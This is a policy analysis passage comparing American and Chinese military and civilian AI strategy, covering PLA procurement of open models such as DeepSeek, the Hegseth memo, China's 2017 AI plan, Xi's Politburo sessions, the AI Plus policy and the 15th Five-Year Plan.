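Suppose that American developers are three months ahead, and that China's military takes five months to field a model. If the Pentagon takes 12 months, as it sometimes has, Chinese soldiers are four months ahead, even though China's developers are behind. If the Pentagon takes one month, American soldiers are seven months ahead. If open models then close the gap between developers, American soldiers are still four months ahead. These numbers are only illustrative. Putting a chatbot on an office network is also much easier than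 putting a model into a missile defense system.

Hegseth openly accepts that moving fast also carries risks. He writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably an AI system does what its operators intend. That position is reasonable for a tool that drafts memos but harder to defend for one that picks targets, since a fast system that attacks the wrong targets gives no advantage.

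Trump gave the approach more formal authority in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which replaced Biden's national security memorandum on AI. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it drops Biden's several layers of review before deployment but keeps his language on human accountability and civil liberties. The memorandum tells agencies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available "without delay, ensuring technological overmatch", and to adapt "commercial or open-source AI technologies". At least in this document, then, open models count as a military input.

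The memorandum gives another reason to want open models. According to the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), it directs agencies to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that soldiers depend on. In his memo, Hegseth had already asked for models without usage policies that limit lawful military work, and for contracts that permit "any lawful use". A company that sells a closed model has to promise these things, and the Pentagon has to trust the promise. If the Pentagon ran an open model on its own computers, it would not need a promise that the company won't disable it. The agreements that the administration advertises are still with companies, eight of which agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on the department's classified networks.

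### Intelligentized warfare

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) describes its modernization in three stages. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains them as mechanization, which means modern vehicles and weapons; informatization, which adds networks and data; and intelligentization, which adds AI and related technologies. After the third stage, the PLA expects intelligentized warfare, in which AI helps interpret sensor data, choose targets and coordinate weapons.

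The PLA's ideas about how to win explain why it wants this. One is "system destruction warfare", in which an army tries to paralyze its enemy by hitting communications, sensors and command posts instead of destroying every tank and ship. Another is "multi-domain precision warfare", in which AI helps find the weak points to hit. Both make it important to see and decide faster than the opponent. The PLA also hopes that AI will make up for what it sees as weaknesses in its own officers.

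China's 2019 defense white paper, a general public statement of military policy, described intelligent warfare as approaching, but conceded that the PLA was still far behind the world's leading militaries and warned that the technological gap could grow. By March 2026, when the legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, intelligent warfare had become a priority. *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* (Nishanth P, 2026) reports that the plan's military goals emphasize AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, and networks that connect them. The prize is a military that can match the American one and perhaps beat it, and winning it doesn't depend on being first to general AI. Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure* quotes a Foreign Affairs article in which Probasco and her co-authors wrote that the PLA is "not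 waiting for AI breakthroughs".

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of letting its armed forces use technology that civilian companies and universities develop. Open models are especially convenient under this policy because the military can use a company's published model without commissioning its own.

### What the PLA has asked to buy

The best public evidence about Chinese military AI comes from notices in which PLA units invite companies to bid for work. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024, translated them with a language model, and read a large share of those about command, intelligence and targeting. Many units wanted to detect ships and submarines or to interfere with satellites. One wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. None of the notices was for a major weapons system. Most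 had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the projects were experiments.

These requests closely match American priorities. In August 2026 the White House published its first national security science and technology strategy since 1995. According to Lawfare, the strategy singles out three areas of battlefield advantage: undersea, space, and AI and autonomy. The PLA is looking for AI that would weaken the American lead undersea and in space.

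The 2023–24 notices came before DeepSeek's R1 model, so later studies cover open models more fully. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents over about six months of 2025 that called for tools built on DeepSeek. The PLA's procurement website posts around 25,000 notices a day, or several million in six months, so these documents are a tiny share of the total. Reuters reporters saw a dozen tenders from 2025 that named DeepSeek and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). They could not verify every tender that Jamestown had found (BusinessWorld).

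In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick review thousands of notices from three years and describe what some Chinese military units wanted AI models for. In August 2025, one unit asked for a DeepSeek system that could translate, answer questions, analyze flight paths and compare images. Others wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles or to support "psychological attack". A unit in Anhui province wanted to connect DeepSeek to a cyber range, a closed network where people practice cyberattacks and defense.

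In a May 2025 request, a PLA laboratory sought 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States does not allow it to buy, for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. Sixteen chips fill two ordinary servers, so a military can do useful research with open models on very little hardware. The only 70-billion-parameter model DeepSeek had published by then was a version of Meta's open Llama model, trained further on answers from DeepSeek's R1. If this is the model the laboratory meant, it planned to run a descendant of an American open model on American chips.

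In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open models. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the report's military evidence includes an October 2024 request to run models from the Chinese company Zhipu on a military office network and a January 2026 request for servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. A July notice called for a cyber range with DeepSeek supporting "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from the Anhui request of March 2025, so the two documents may describe the same program. The committees did not identify any real operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

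A weakness of all these studies is that a notice shows what a unit wanted, not whether the product worked. Contract awards are slightly better evidence, because they show that someone agreed to supply the product. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024, which went to 1,560 organizations. Eleven of the 15 most frequent winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties. Jamestown, by contrast, found that private companies had won most of the DeepSeek contracts. Open models may partly explain this, since a small company can adapt a published model for a military customer without paying to train one.

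PLA researchers have mixed opinions of DeepSeek in the papers that Jamestown collected. Some praise it for running on Huawei's chips and needing less computing power, which makes it useful on vehicles that lose their connection during jamming. Others complain of unstable results, tests on small samples and a tendency to choose targets too aggressively. Some worry that its openness could expose code or let an enemy tamper with a model. The papers vary in quality. Researchers at an artillery academy reportedly call R1 too large for small vehicles and recommend the "more compact" V3, although the two models have the same number of parameters.

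The PLA also learns from American models directly. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the models behind the PLA's intelligence tools very likely include some from Meta and OpenAI. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). Keeping a model closed therefore slows a rival down but does not fully prevent it from learning from the model. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries can extract the logic of publicly released frontier models without breaking into any Pentagon system.

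### If both armies run the same model

When a country downloads an open model for its navy, any gain reduces its rival's advantage. The size of that gain depends on what else the military needs that doesn't come with the model's weights. A model that recognizes submarines has to learn from sonar recordings, which navies keep secret. A model that recommends targets needs live data from satellites and drones, enough chips to process it, links to the weapons, and officers who have practiced with the system and know when to distrust it.

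Suppose an army's strength in AI equals the quality of its model multiplied by the quality of everything else, including data, chips and training. If the United States has a model worth 10 and everything else worth 5, and China has 6 and 4, their totals are 50 and 24. If both can use an open model worth 10, China's total rises to 40 and the gap shrinks from 26 to 10. But if a later open model is twice as good, the totals become 100 and 80, and the gap grows to 20. Sharing models reduces the lead at first, but each later improvement in the shared model makes the remaining differences matter more.

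The weak point of this example is the multiplication, which is valid only if AI helps a skilled force more than an unskilled one. The PLA hopes instead that AI will substitute for skill its officers lack. If it does, giving both armies the same model would help the weaker one more and could nearly close the gap. Experience with civilian AI gives some support to both possibilities. A military that relied on AI because it didn't trust its officers' judgment would also have nobody well placed to notice the AI's mistakes.

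It is also uncertain which military has the better complements to AI. Hegseth says no other military can replicate America's combat data, and China has not fought a major war since 1979. But American forces spent most of the past two decades fighting insurgents, and recordings from Afghanistan would help little in a naval war near Taiwan. China has been watching those waters closely for years. American forces probably have the advantage in chips, which is one reason McFaul and Bresnick want strict export controls. They argue the PLA uses models from commercial laboratories, so slowing those laboratories would slow the PLA. That argument holds only while the best open models come from China. If an American company publishes a better one, the PLA can use that instead, though export controls would still limit how many copies it can run.

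Neither government's public strategies state or deny this reasoning. Hegseth comes closest to stating it when he emphasizes data, computing power and speed, and says that "our data advantage is meaningless" if soldiers can't use it. But his memo never mentions open-weight models or the possibility that the enemy has the same model. The Pentagon's annual report on China, quoted in DefenseScoop (2025), acknowledges that Chinese models narrowed the performance gap in 2024 but treats this as progress by China's companies and universities. The House committees go further and write that one can no longer assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. They mostly want competitive American open models.

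Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and the official responsible for the military's technology, also wants an American alternative to Chinese open models. According to *美超六成AI词元用在中国开源AI模型 美国寻求自研替代方案* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview with Bloomberg, he said that Chinese open models process more than 60 percent of the tokens (small chunks of text) that AI users in America consume. The figure probably depends heavily on which services one counts. Michael was worried about ecosystems, specifically that America would come to depend on Chinese models if it had no alternative of its own.

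### What remains classified

Hegseth's memo has a classified annex with further projects. KCSI's *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy* notes that the public defense strategy is only the unclassified summary of a secret document. The PLA publishes notices partly to attract companies that have never worked for it, so they probably overrepresent cheap commercial software and the open models that come with it. More sensitive work would go to state-owned companies and military institutes without public notices.

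The public documents describe many modest improvements in speed and accuracy, which fits a long competition in which neither side wins outright. They contain no plan to use AI to disable an opponent's nuclear forces, but a government with such a plan would have good reason to classify it, so the prize in secret plans could be different.

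## China's 2017 AI plan and Xi Jinping's speeches to the Politburo

The Chinese military's AI projects are part of a larger, mostly civilian national effort. The State Council set the direction of that effort in the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, released on July 20, 2017, and addressed to every province and ministry (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, the analyst Matt Sheehan ranks the plan above the AI Plus policy that the State Council issued eight years later.

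### Three steps to 2030

The plan sets goals for three dates, each with a minimum size for the AI industry.

| Date | Where Chinese AI should stand | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
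| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications world-leading overall; a leading world center of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

The 2025 target for the core industry was worth about $59 billion at the time, according to Bloomberg's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017). Meeting the targets on schedule would take growth of about 22 percent a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20 percent a year after that, which is fast but not unusual for a young technology industry. The State Council didn't define "core" or "related", but it expected the related industries to be about seven to twelve times as large. It therefore expected most of the money to come from sectors that AI would stimulate, such as manufacturing and medicine, rather than from AI companies.

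The plan compares China with the rest of the world in its technological goals, which have no numbers attached. None of its output targets makes such a comparison, so China could meet all of them and still be far behind the United States, or miss them and be ahead.

### Four reasons for wanting AI

The State Council's first reason for the 2017 plan was that AI had become "a new focus of international competition". It argued that developed countries were making plans for AI, so China had to take the strategic initiative and create new competitive advantages.

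The same passage mentions national security, which the State Council addresses again under military-civil fusion, one of the plan's six main tasks. The plan gives that task a single paragraph, which calls for AI to support command decisions, war games and military equipment, and for defense laboratories and civilian companies to share their results.

The 2017 plan devotes much more space to the economic reason. China's growth had slowed, and the State Council wanted AI to be a new source of it. Its officials had given the same reason a year earlier in a smaller plan, translated by CSET as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, which aimed to "cultivate new momentum for economic development".

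The remaining reason is social governance. Some of this is ordinary public service, such as better hospitals, care for an aging population and less traffic. But the State Council also wanted AI to detect changes in "group cognition" and psychology early enough for officials to respond, and called AI's role in keeping society stable "irreplaceable". Such monitoring would be valuable to the Communist Party whether or not China led the world in AI.

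To grow through AI, China needs access to the technology, even if it isn't first. The State Council admitted that China was well behind in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and software. If a rival withheld these, China's factories and hospitals would suffer as well as its army. So part of the prize for China is not depending on anyone else for the technology it wants to spread.

### What open source meant in 2017

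"Open-Source and Open" is one of the plan's four basic principles. The others are that technology should lead, that the state should plan the system as a whole, and that the market should dominate. Today's open language models did not exist yet, and Google researchers had described the transformer, the design behind them, only a month before the plan.

The State Council mostly had software tools in mind. It wanted Chinese open-source platforms with a "unified computing framework" for deep learning and other methods. A framework is ready-made code that developers use to build and train models. Google's framework, TensorFlow, released in 2015, was already popular around the world.

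Under the State Council's Chinese text, leading companies would build these platforms, and small companies would use them to develop products without writing everything from scratch. State-funded researchers would share basic theory and common technologies. Companies and laboratories would also open some platforms to the public so that more people could learn about AI. In each case, openness would speed up adoption inside China.

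The principle covers more than its name suggests, because the same paragraph also calls for military and civilian organizations to share research and for China to take part in AI research and governance worldwide. It doesn't require companies to give everything away, and elsewhere the State Council asks for stronger patent protection.

The 2017 plan also contains an early version of the ecosystem prize. The State Council complained that China's companies and research institutes had not yet formed an ecosystem with international influence, though this is hard to recognize in DigiChina's English translation, which uses "ecological cycles" for "ecosystem." The State Council also hoped that Chinese technical standards would "go out" and bring Chinese AI products to foreign markets. But it didn't connect this hope with open source, and the idea of winning foreign users by giving them Chinese models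 came later.

A framework is also much less sensitive than a trained model, because rivals who get it still need data, chips and skill to build a model with it. The State Council didn't have to decide in 2017 whether Chinese companies should publish the weights of their best models, so its open-source principle is weak evidence of what the council would want for a frontier model.

### Xi's two study sessions

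The Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top officials, holds regular study sessions. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes them as two-hour meetings at which an expert usually gives a lecture that Party staff have vetted and rehearsed. Xi Jinping then speaks, and the state news agency Xinhua publishes a summary. The sessions normally confirm and publicize Xi's views and rarely introduce new policy.

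The Politburo held its first session on AI on October 31, 2018. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), Xi calls AI a "strategic technology" that would help China "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition". He wanted China to be in the front ranks of AI theory and to have AI's core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". He also said that AI had a "lead goose" effect. An article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu explains that the goose is AI itself, which pulls along manufacturing, farming, medicine and other sectors.

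The second session was on April 25, 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. Xi repeated much of his earlier message. In CSIS's translation, he calls AI a strategic technology, says China has plenty of data and a huge market, and wants self-reliance and "the initiative". He also says China has "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technologies.

Applications received more emphasis in 2025 than in 2018, when Xi had asked for development guided by demand. Xinhua's 2025 headline put "application-oriented" next to self-reliance. ChinaTalk thinks the phrase implies spreading existing technologies more than creating new ones.

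Xi was also more specific about self-reliance. The 2018 readout had mentioned core technologies without saying which. Now he named high-end chips and basic software, and called for a system of AI hardware and software that China could control. American chip controls are the obvious cause of the urgency, although the State Council had listed high-end chips as a weakness five years before those controls began. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese AI policy changes with the leadership's view of how well the country's technology and economy are doing. The growing attention to chips fits that account, since DeepSeek had just shown that Chinese developers could build excellent models but still needed American hardware.

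Neither readout mentions open source. This is surprising in the 2025 readout, because DeepSeek's open model R1 had just made the company famous. Xi asked for "open sharing" of data and said AI could be an "international public good". ChinaTalk suggests he may have been alluding to how a developer in Indonesia can download R1 and build on it, but Xi didn't say so.

Xi didn't mention general AI either. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions, Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that he also left out language models. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concludes that China thinks it can win its competition with the United States by adopting AI rather than racing to general AI. Paul Triolo, one of the translators of the 2017 plan, reads the passage on chips as a response to what Chinese leaders probably see as an existential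 threat, and concludes that it is "game on for AI supremacy".

Both purposes require chips, so that passage can't settle the question. The headline and the rest of the readout support Loke's reading. But leaving general AI out of a short public summary doesn't mean Chinese leaders oppose it. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thinks Chinese policymakers would accept general AI if it were useful and reasonably safe.

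The Politburo has not held another session on AI since then, judging by a People's Daily Online list that runs to April 2026. The closest was a January 2026 session on industries of the future, where Xi again spoke of a "competitive edge" and of "seizing initiative", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026).

### Whether the plan is a bid for dominance

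Many foreign readers have understood these texts as a claim to world dominance. MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) recounts that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt cited the 2017 plan as proof that China might overtake America, and that senior military officers compared the contest to the space race. European Chamber's *China's AI Ambitions* describes the plan's target as making China "the dominant global player" by 2030. After the 2018 session, Bishop (2018), who writes a newsletter on China, saw AI as a battleground whose winner would have "massive economic, social and military advantages". This is a fair guess at what China's leaders believe, but the readout doesn't say that only one country can have those advantages.

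The plan's goal for 2030 is for China to become what DigiChina translates as "the world's primary AI innovation center" (*shijie zhuyao rengong zhineng chuangxin zhongxin*). Chinese has no word for "the" or "a", and *zhuyao* can mean either "main" or "major", so the phrase could describe a single leading center or one of several. Near the start of the plan, the State Council uses the same two words, *shijie zhuyao*, for "the world's major developed countries". That doesn't prove that it meant "a major center", but it makes this reading at least as natural as "the primary center".

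DigiChina's translation also omits the word *zongti*, or "overall", from the goal of making China's AI theory, technology and applications world-leading. China Justice Observer (2017) translates it as "generally". With this qualifier, China could meet the goal while behind in some areas.

The plan's closest word to "dominance" is *zhudaoquan*, the power to lead or control. The State Council uses it for what developed countries are trying to get. For China, it uses *zhudong*, "initiative", the ability to act without waiting for others. DigiChina translates both as "initiative", so an English reader can't see the difference. The State Council could have chosen the milder word to be polite about its own ambitions, and the two words may well describe similar behavior.

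Translations of Xi's 2025 remarks also differ. CSET, in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translates his goal in AI as "win superiority", while CSIS translates it as "gain an advantage". "Advantage" is the safer translation of the original word, *youshi*, because Xi uses the same word in the readout for the strengths of China's system of mobilizing national resources.

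Other phrases support the stronger reading. The State Council wants China to occupy the "commanding heights" of AI technology by 2030, a military metaphor for a position that only one side can hold. It also wants China to have a "first-mover advantage" and lead world trends in AI. Wang Zhigang, then vice minister of science, called the plan a step toward making China "a global leader in science and technology", in the wording of Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017). The plan is clearly about leadership and not only domestic goals, but it never names the United States or describes anything China would do to a country that lost.

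Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that the 2017 plan made generalizable intelligence a long-term research aim and that general AI has since become an explicit policy goal. The Chinese term for general AI appears once in the plan, in a list of research topics that includes mathematical models for it. DigiChina translates the term as "common AI," which obscures the reference. The State Council also hoped for human-machine systems whose learning and thinking would "approach or exceed" human levels. Some officials were therefore thinking about very capable AI in 2017, but the plan set no separate deadline or target for it. Jamestown's argument is stronger for the years after 2020, when local governments began general AI projects.

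The rest of the plan looks like industrial policy. It covers self-driving trains, smart courts, polar robots, fish farms and orchards, without ranking them. It contains no budget, and the State Council instead tells officials to make full use of existing funds and attract private investment. In his MacroPolo article, Sheehan argued that what mattered most was how provinces and cities carried the plan out. A long list helps with this because a farming province and a port city can each find something in it to support.

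Local governments in more than 20 provinces had responded with at least 30 AI policies by the end of 2018, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation. Their choices mattered a lot because provincial and local governments accounted for 59 percent of China's public spending on science and technology in 2015–16. The industry ministry turned some of the broad goals into measurable ones in an action plan for 2018 to 2020, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018).

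The 2017 plan seems best described as industrial policy aimed at leadership in AI. The State Council wanted China to be among the leading countries, perhaps ahead of all others, and used the normal methods of Chinese economic planning to pursue that goal. The text doesn't state an aim of dominating other countries.

### How far China met the targets

Industry minister Li Lecheng put the 2025 output of China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the target for 2025 and already above the target for 2030.

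The 2020 output target was probably easy too. *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a report by the state research institute CAICT, estimates that the core industry was worth over 900 billion yuan in 2024, after growing 24 percent in a year. If the industry had only just met the target of 150 billion yuan in 2020, it would have needed to grow by about 57 percent a year to reach that size. Unless growth was far faster before 2024, the industry must have been worth more than 150 billion yuan in 2020.

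These numbers depend heavily on what officials count. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City* (2025) reports nearly 350 billion yuan for the capital in 2024 and calls this half of the national total, which would make the total about 700 billion, not 900 billion. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) reports over 550 billion yuan for Shanghai in 2025 after growth of more than 30 percent, which implies roughly 420 billion in 2024. Together the two cities would have had 770 billion in 2024, more than the national total implied by Beijing's figures. Shanghai may be using a wider definition of the industry. Local officials also have a reason to count generously, because the central government has told them to make AI grow.

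Even an accurate total would measure only the industry's sales. MERICS, a German research institute on China, notes that many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit and suggests that productivity per worker would be a better measure of whether AI is helping the economy.

The technological goals had mixed results. In 2020 China was strong in image and speech recognition, but no Chinese laboratory had a language model close to OpenAI's GPT-3, so China matched the world's best only in some fields. The more modest goal for 2025 required only "some" technologies to be world-leading, and China's open models probably met it. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) reports that 40 percent of the world's large models were Chinese, but this is weaker evidence because anyone can add to the count by slightly retraining an existing model.

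The State Council's 2017 plan also set a goal of major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that basic theory was still one of China's weak points.

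## China's AI Plus policy and the 15th Five-Year Plan

In August 2025, four months after Xi told the Politburo that China was still weak in basic theory, the State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025, translated in full by CSET). The policy is mostly about putting existing AI to use. In March 2026, the National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which continues AI Plus through 2030. Both texts treat economic adoption as the main prize, more plainly than any American document does. The five-year plan also contains a few words about general AI, and foreign readers disagree about what they mean.

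### Six fields and three dates

The State Council wants AI used in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Within these fields it asks for crop breeding, home robots, companionship apps, virtual teachers and health assistants. It also wants officials to steer investment toward uses of AI that create jobs, because it expects AI to threaten other jobs. Governance includes disaster relief and government paperwork, but also early warning for the police, so the 2017 plan's interest in social control remains as one item among many.

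| Date | Use of smart devices and AI agents | The wider economy |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Over 70 percent | Core industries of the "intelligent economy" growing rapidly |
| 2030 | Over 90 percent | The intelligent economy a major source of growth |
| 2035 | No figure | China fully in a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" |

Like the 2017 output targets, these goals don't compare China with any other country. China and the United States could both reach 90 percent, so both could win this prize.

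One phrase does sound like a race. In CSET's translation, China will "take the lead" by 2027 in integrating AI with the six fields. The Chinese word, *shuaixian*, means doing something before others do, but the others could be foreign countries or the parts of China's economy that will follow the six fields. The official English summary on gov.cn, the government's website, has "significant progress" instead. Its translators may have softened the phrase for foreigners, but the figures that follow it support the milder version.

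The State Council put the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, in charge of coordination and told each region to adapt the policy to its own conditions. Some regions have adapted it very little. In November 2026 the northeastern province of Jilin published its own AI Plus plan, which repeats the national goal of over 90 percent adoption of applications such as smart devices and AI agents by 2030, according to 第一财经's *吉林：到2030年新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率超90％* (2026). Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, describes the national figures as signals to officials and companies about where Beijing wants them to put their effort. A province can respond to such a signal by copying the number without deciding how to measure it.

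### What 70 percent could mean

The United States Studies Centre in Sydney points out in *Intelligent everything* that the State Council gave no guidance on how to measure "penetration". The percentage could be of people, companies or devices. Geopolitechs, in *China releases AI Plus policy*, interprets it as a share of people, and expects AI tools to become daily necessities for more than 70 percent of them. The Chinese wording is looser. It refers to the spread of applications "such as" smart devices and agents, which leaves even the list of products open.

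Whether penetration is measured by sales or by phones in use makes a large difference. Suppose people replace their phones every four years, and 80 percent of phones sold from now on have enough AI to qualify. Measured by sales, penetration is 80 percent immediately. After two years, only half the phones in use are new, so only 40 percent of phones in use qualify. Officials could then report that China had beaten the target or that it was 30 points short, depending on the measure they used.

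Ministries have started to decide which devices qualify. 中国电子报 (2026), an electronics industry newspaper, describes a series of national standards that define AI devices, sort them into grades and specify how to test them. No one has yet decided which grade counts toward the 70 percent target.

The best figures on individual use come from the China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet use. It counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8 percent of the population, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). By the end of June 2026, the number had passed 700 million, or over 50 percent (Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026)). The share rose by at least seven percentage points in six months, and three more half-years at that pace would bring it to about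 72 percent at the end of 2027, just above the target.

This is only a rough projection, because growth usually slows once the keenest people have joined. It also matters whether the 2030 target of 90 percent refers to internet users or to the whole population. China had 1.125 billion internet users at the end of 2025, and 700 million is already about 62 percent of that number. Internet users made up 80.1 percent of the population, so if the target means 90 percent of all Chinese people, more people would have to use AI than now use the internet. The State Council probably had another measure in mind or chose a round number.

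The number of users also shows little about how much they use AI. In the same survey, 76 percent of users said they asked AI questions, but a person who did so once would count as much as one who relied on it all day. TechNode's *China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026) reports a stricter measure from the research company QuestMobile. In May 2026, 499 million people, or about 35 percent of the population, used a dedicated AI app at least once, averaging 183 minutes that month, or six minutes a day. These figures exclude AI features built into phones and other apps, which are a large part of what the State Council wants to spread.

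Adoption by companies seems to be further behind. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reported AI adoption of just over 30 percent among manufacturers "above designated size", which in Chinese statistics means annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (nearly $3 million). The figure excludes China's many smaller workshops, which probably use less AI. It may also include factories whose only use of AI is one camera that checks for scratches.

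So in the summer of 2026 China could have reported 30, 35, 50 or 62 percent, all from respectable sources. Officials are satisfied whichever figure is used. In November 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV reported the NDRC's view that China leads the world in the speed of its AI development and the scale of its AI use. Unlike the State Council's targets, this view compared China with other countries, but CCTV's report gave no figures for them.

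### Chips, computing power and industry in the five-year plan

The five-year plan is much broader than the AI Plus opinions, covering subjects from coal to childcare. Even so, in the DigiChina forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published in AI Safety in China by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, counts only 30, presumably by different rules. More usefully, it observes that the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one is organized around using it productively.

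China's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, available in full English translation, begins its main AI chapters with computing resources. It calls for more national clusters of data centers and feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" ones. It also says that governments should buy or lease computing power from companies, that small businesses should pay less for it, and that the hardware and software should form an "independent, controllable" system. A separate list of scientific priorities starts with high-performance AI chips.

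Export controls help explain the emphasis on supplies. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the DigiChina forum that planners are trying to get more out of the chips China already has. Many Chinese companies and government offices run their own small data centers, where expensive chips can sit idle. She cites an estimate that cloud utilization is about 28 percent in China and 60 percent in the United States. A state can reduce this waste within a few years by linking data centers and moving customers to large clouds, but it can do little to speed up the engineering of better chips.

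After supplies, the 15th Five-Year Plan covers uses of AI. It repeats the six fields of AI Plus in a box of examples that includes forecasting the output of wind and solar farms and putting robots into dangerous jobs. It also says that China should "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". This language is competitive, but it is about using AI in industry, and China could gain that advantage even if the United States led in the models themselves.

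Elsewhere in the outline, the planners want China to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition". Chorzempa likens this to Trump's "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance, and he notes that both countries' plans favor faster development, wide adoption and open models. The tone is similar, but the aims differ more, because several countries can have the initiative in the Chinese sense of freedom to act.

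At a press conference, the head of the NDRC cited the clearest number attached to the plan, a projection that output in AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The State Council had set the same figure for 2030 back in 2017.

### A clause about general AI

The planners mention general AI in half a sentence. They want innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, robots and swarms, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". An official English version of the draft, in Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), omits "actively" and uses the phrase "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence".

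Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention artificial general intelligence. This is a slight overstatement, because the 2017 AI plan included the same Chinese term in a list of research topics, and the Politburo used it briefly in 2023. But a mention in a five-year plan matters more, because ministries will cite it when they ask for money.

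Translators disagree about how to render *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Johanna Costigan, one of the DigiChina forum's editors, prefers "general-purpose" AI, which would describe a tool with many uses rather than a humanlike mind. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, also distinguishes the Chinese term from the American one and connects it with goals such as higher productivity in manufacturing. But Xinhua, China's state news agency, used "artificial general intelligence" knowing how foreigners would understand it, which is evidence against drawing too sharp a line between the two terms.

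The clause could be read as a quiet commitment to general AI. The State Council left general AI out of the AI Plus opinions seven months earlier, so the planners presumably had a reason to include it here. In the same plan, China also promises to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", and "build" is a stronger verb than "explore". But that promise has no deadline and appears in an entry on brain science, after the treatment of brain diseases.

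The other reading is that general AI is one research path among several. The sentence lists four other technologies first, and the next sentence covers developing general-purpose and industry-specific models together. According to AI Safety in China, "exploring pathways" implies neither a near date nor confidence in any particular method. Costigan adds that the premier's work report, released at the same time and setting the government's tasks for 2026, doesn't mention general AI. She concludes that officials consider it worth pursuing but not urgent.

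*Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (Chen 2026), a commentary for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, finds the central government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" given how well Chinese companies were doing. Caixin's summary of the commentary attributes this to fears about jobs, especially for graduates, and adds that state funding favors industrial automation over the most advanced research. Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, so it was not a minor topic, but the plan could still be cautious about AI's most ambitious form.

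The second reading fits the text better. The State Council set dates and percentage targets for the spread of smart devices and named an agency to coordinate the work, but it did none of this for general AI. The clause still matters because it gives researchers and companies the state's approval to pursue general AI. Keeping that option open also requires almost nothing of Beijing.

### What the planners want from open source

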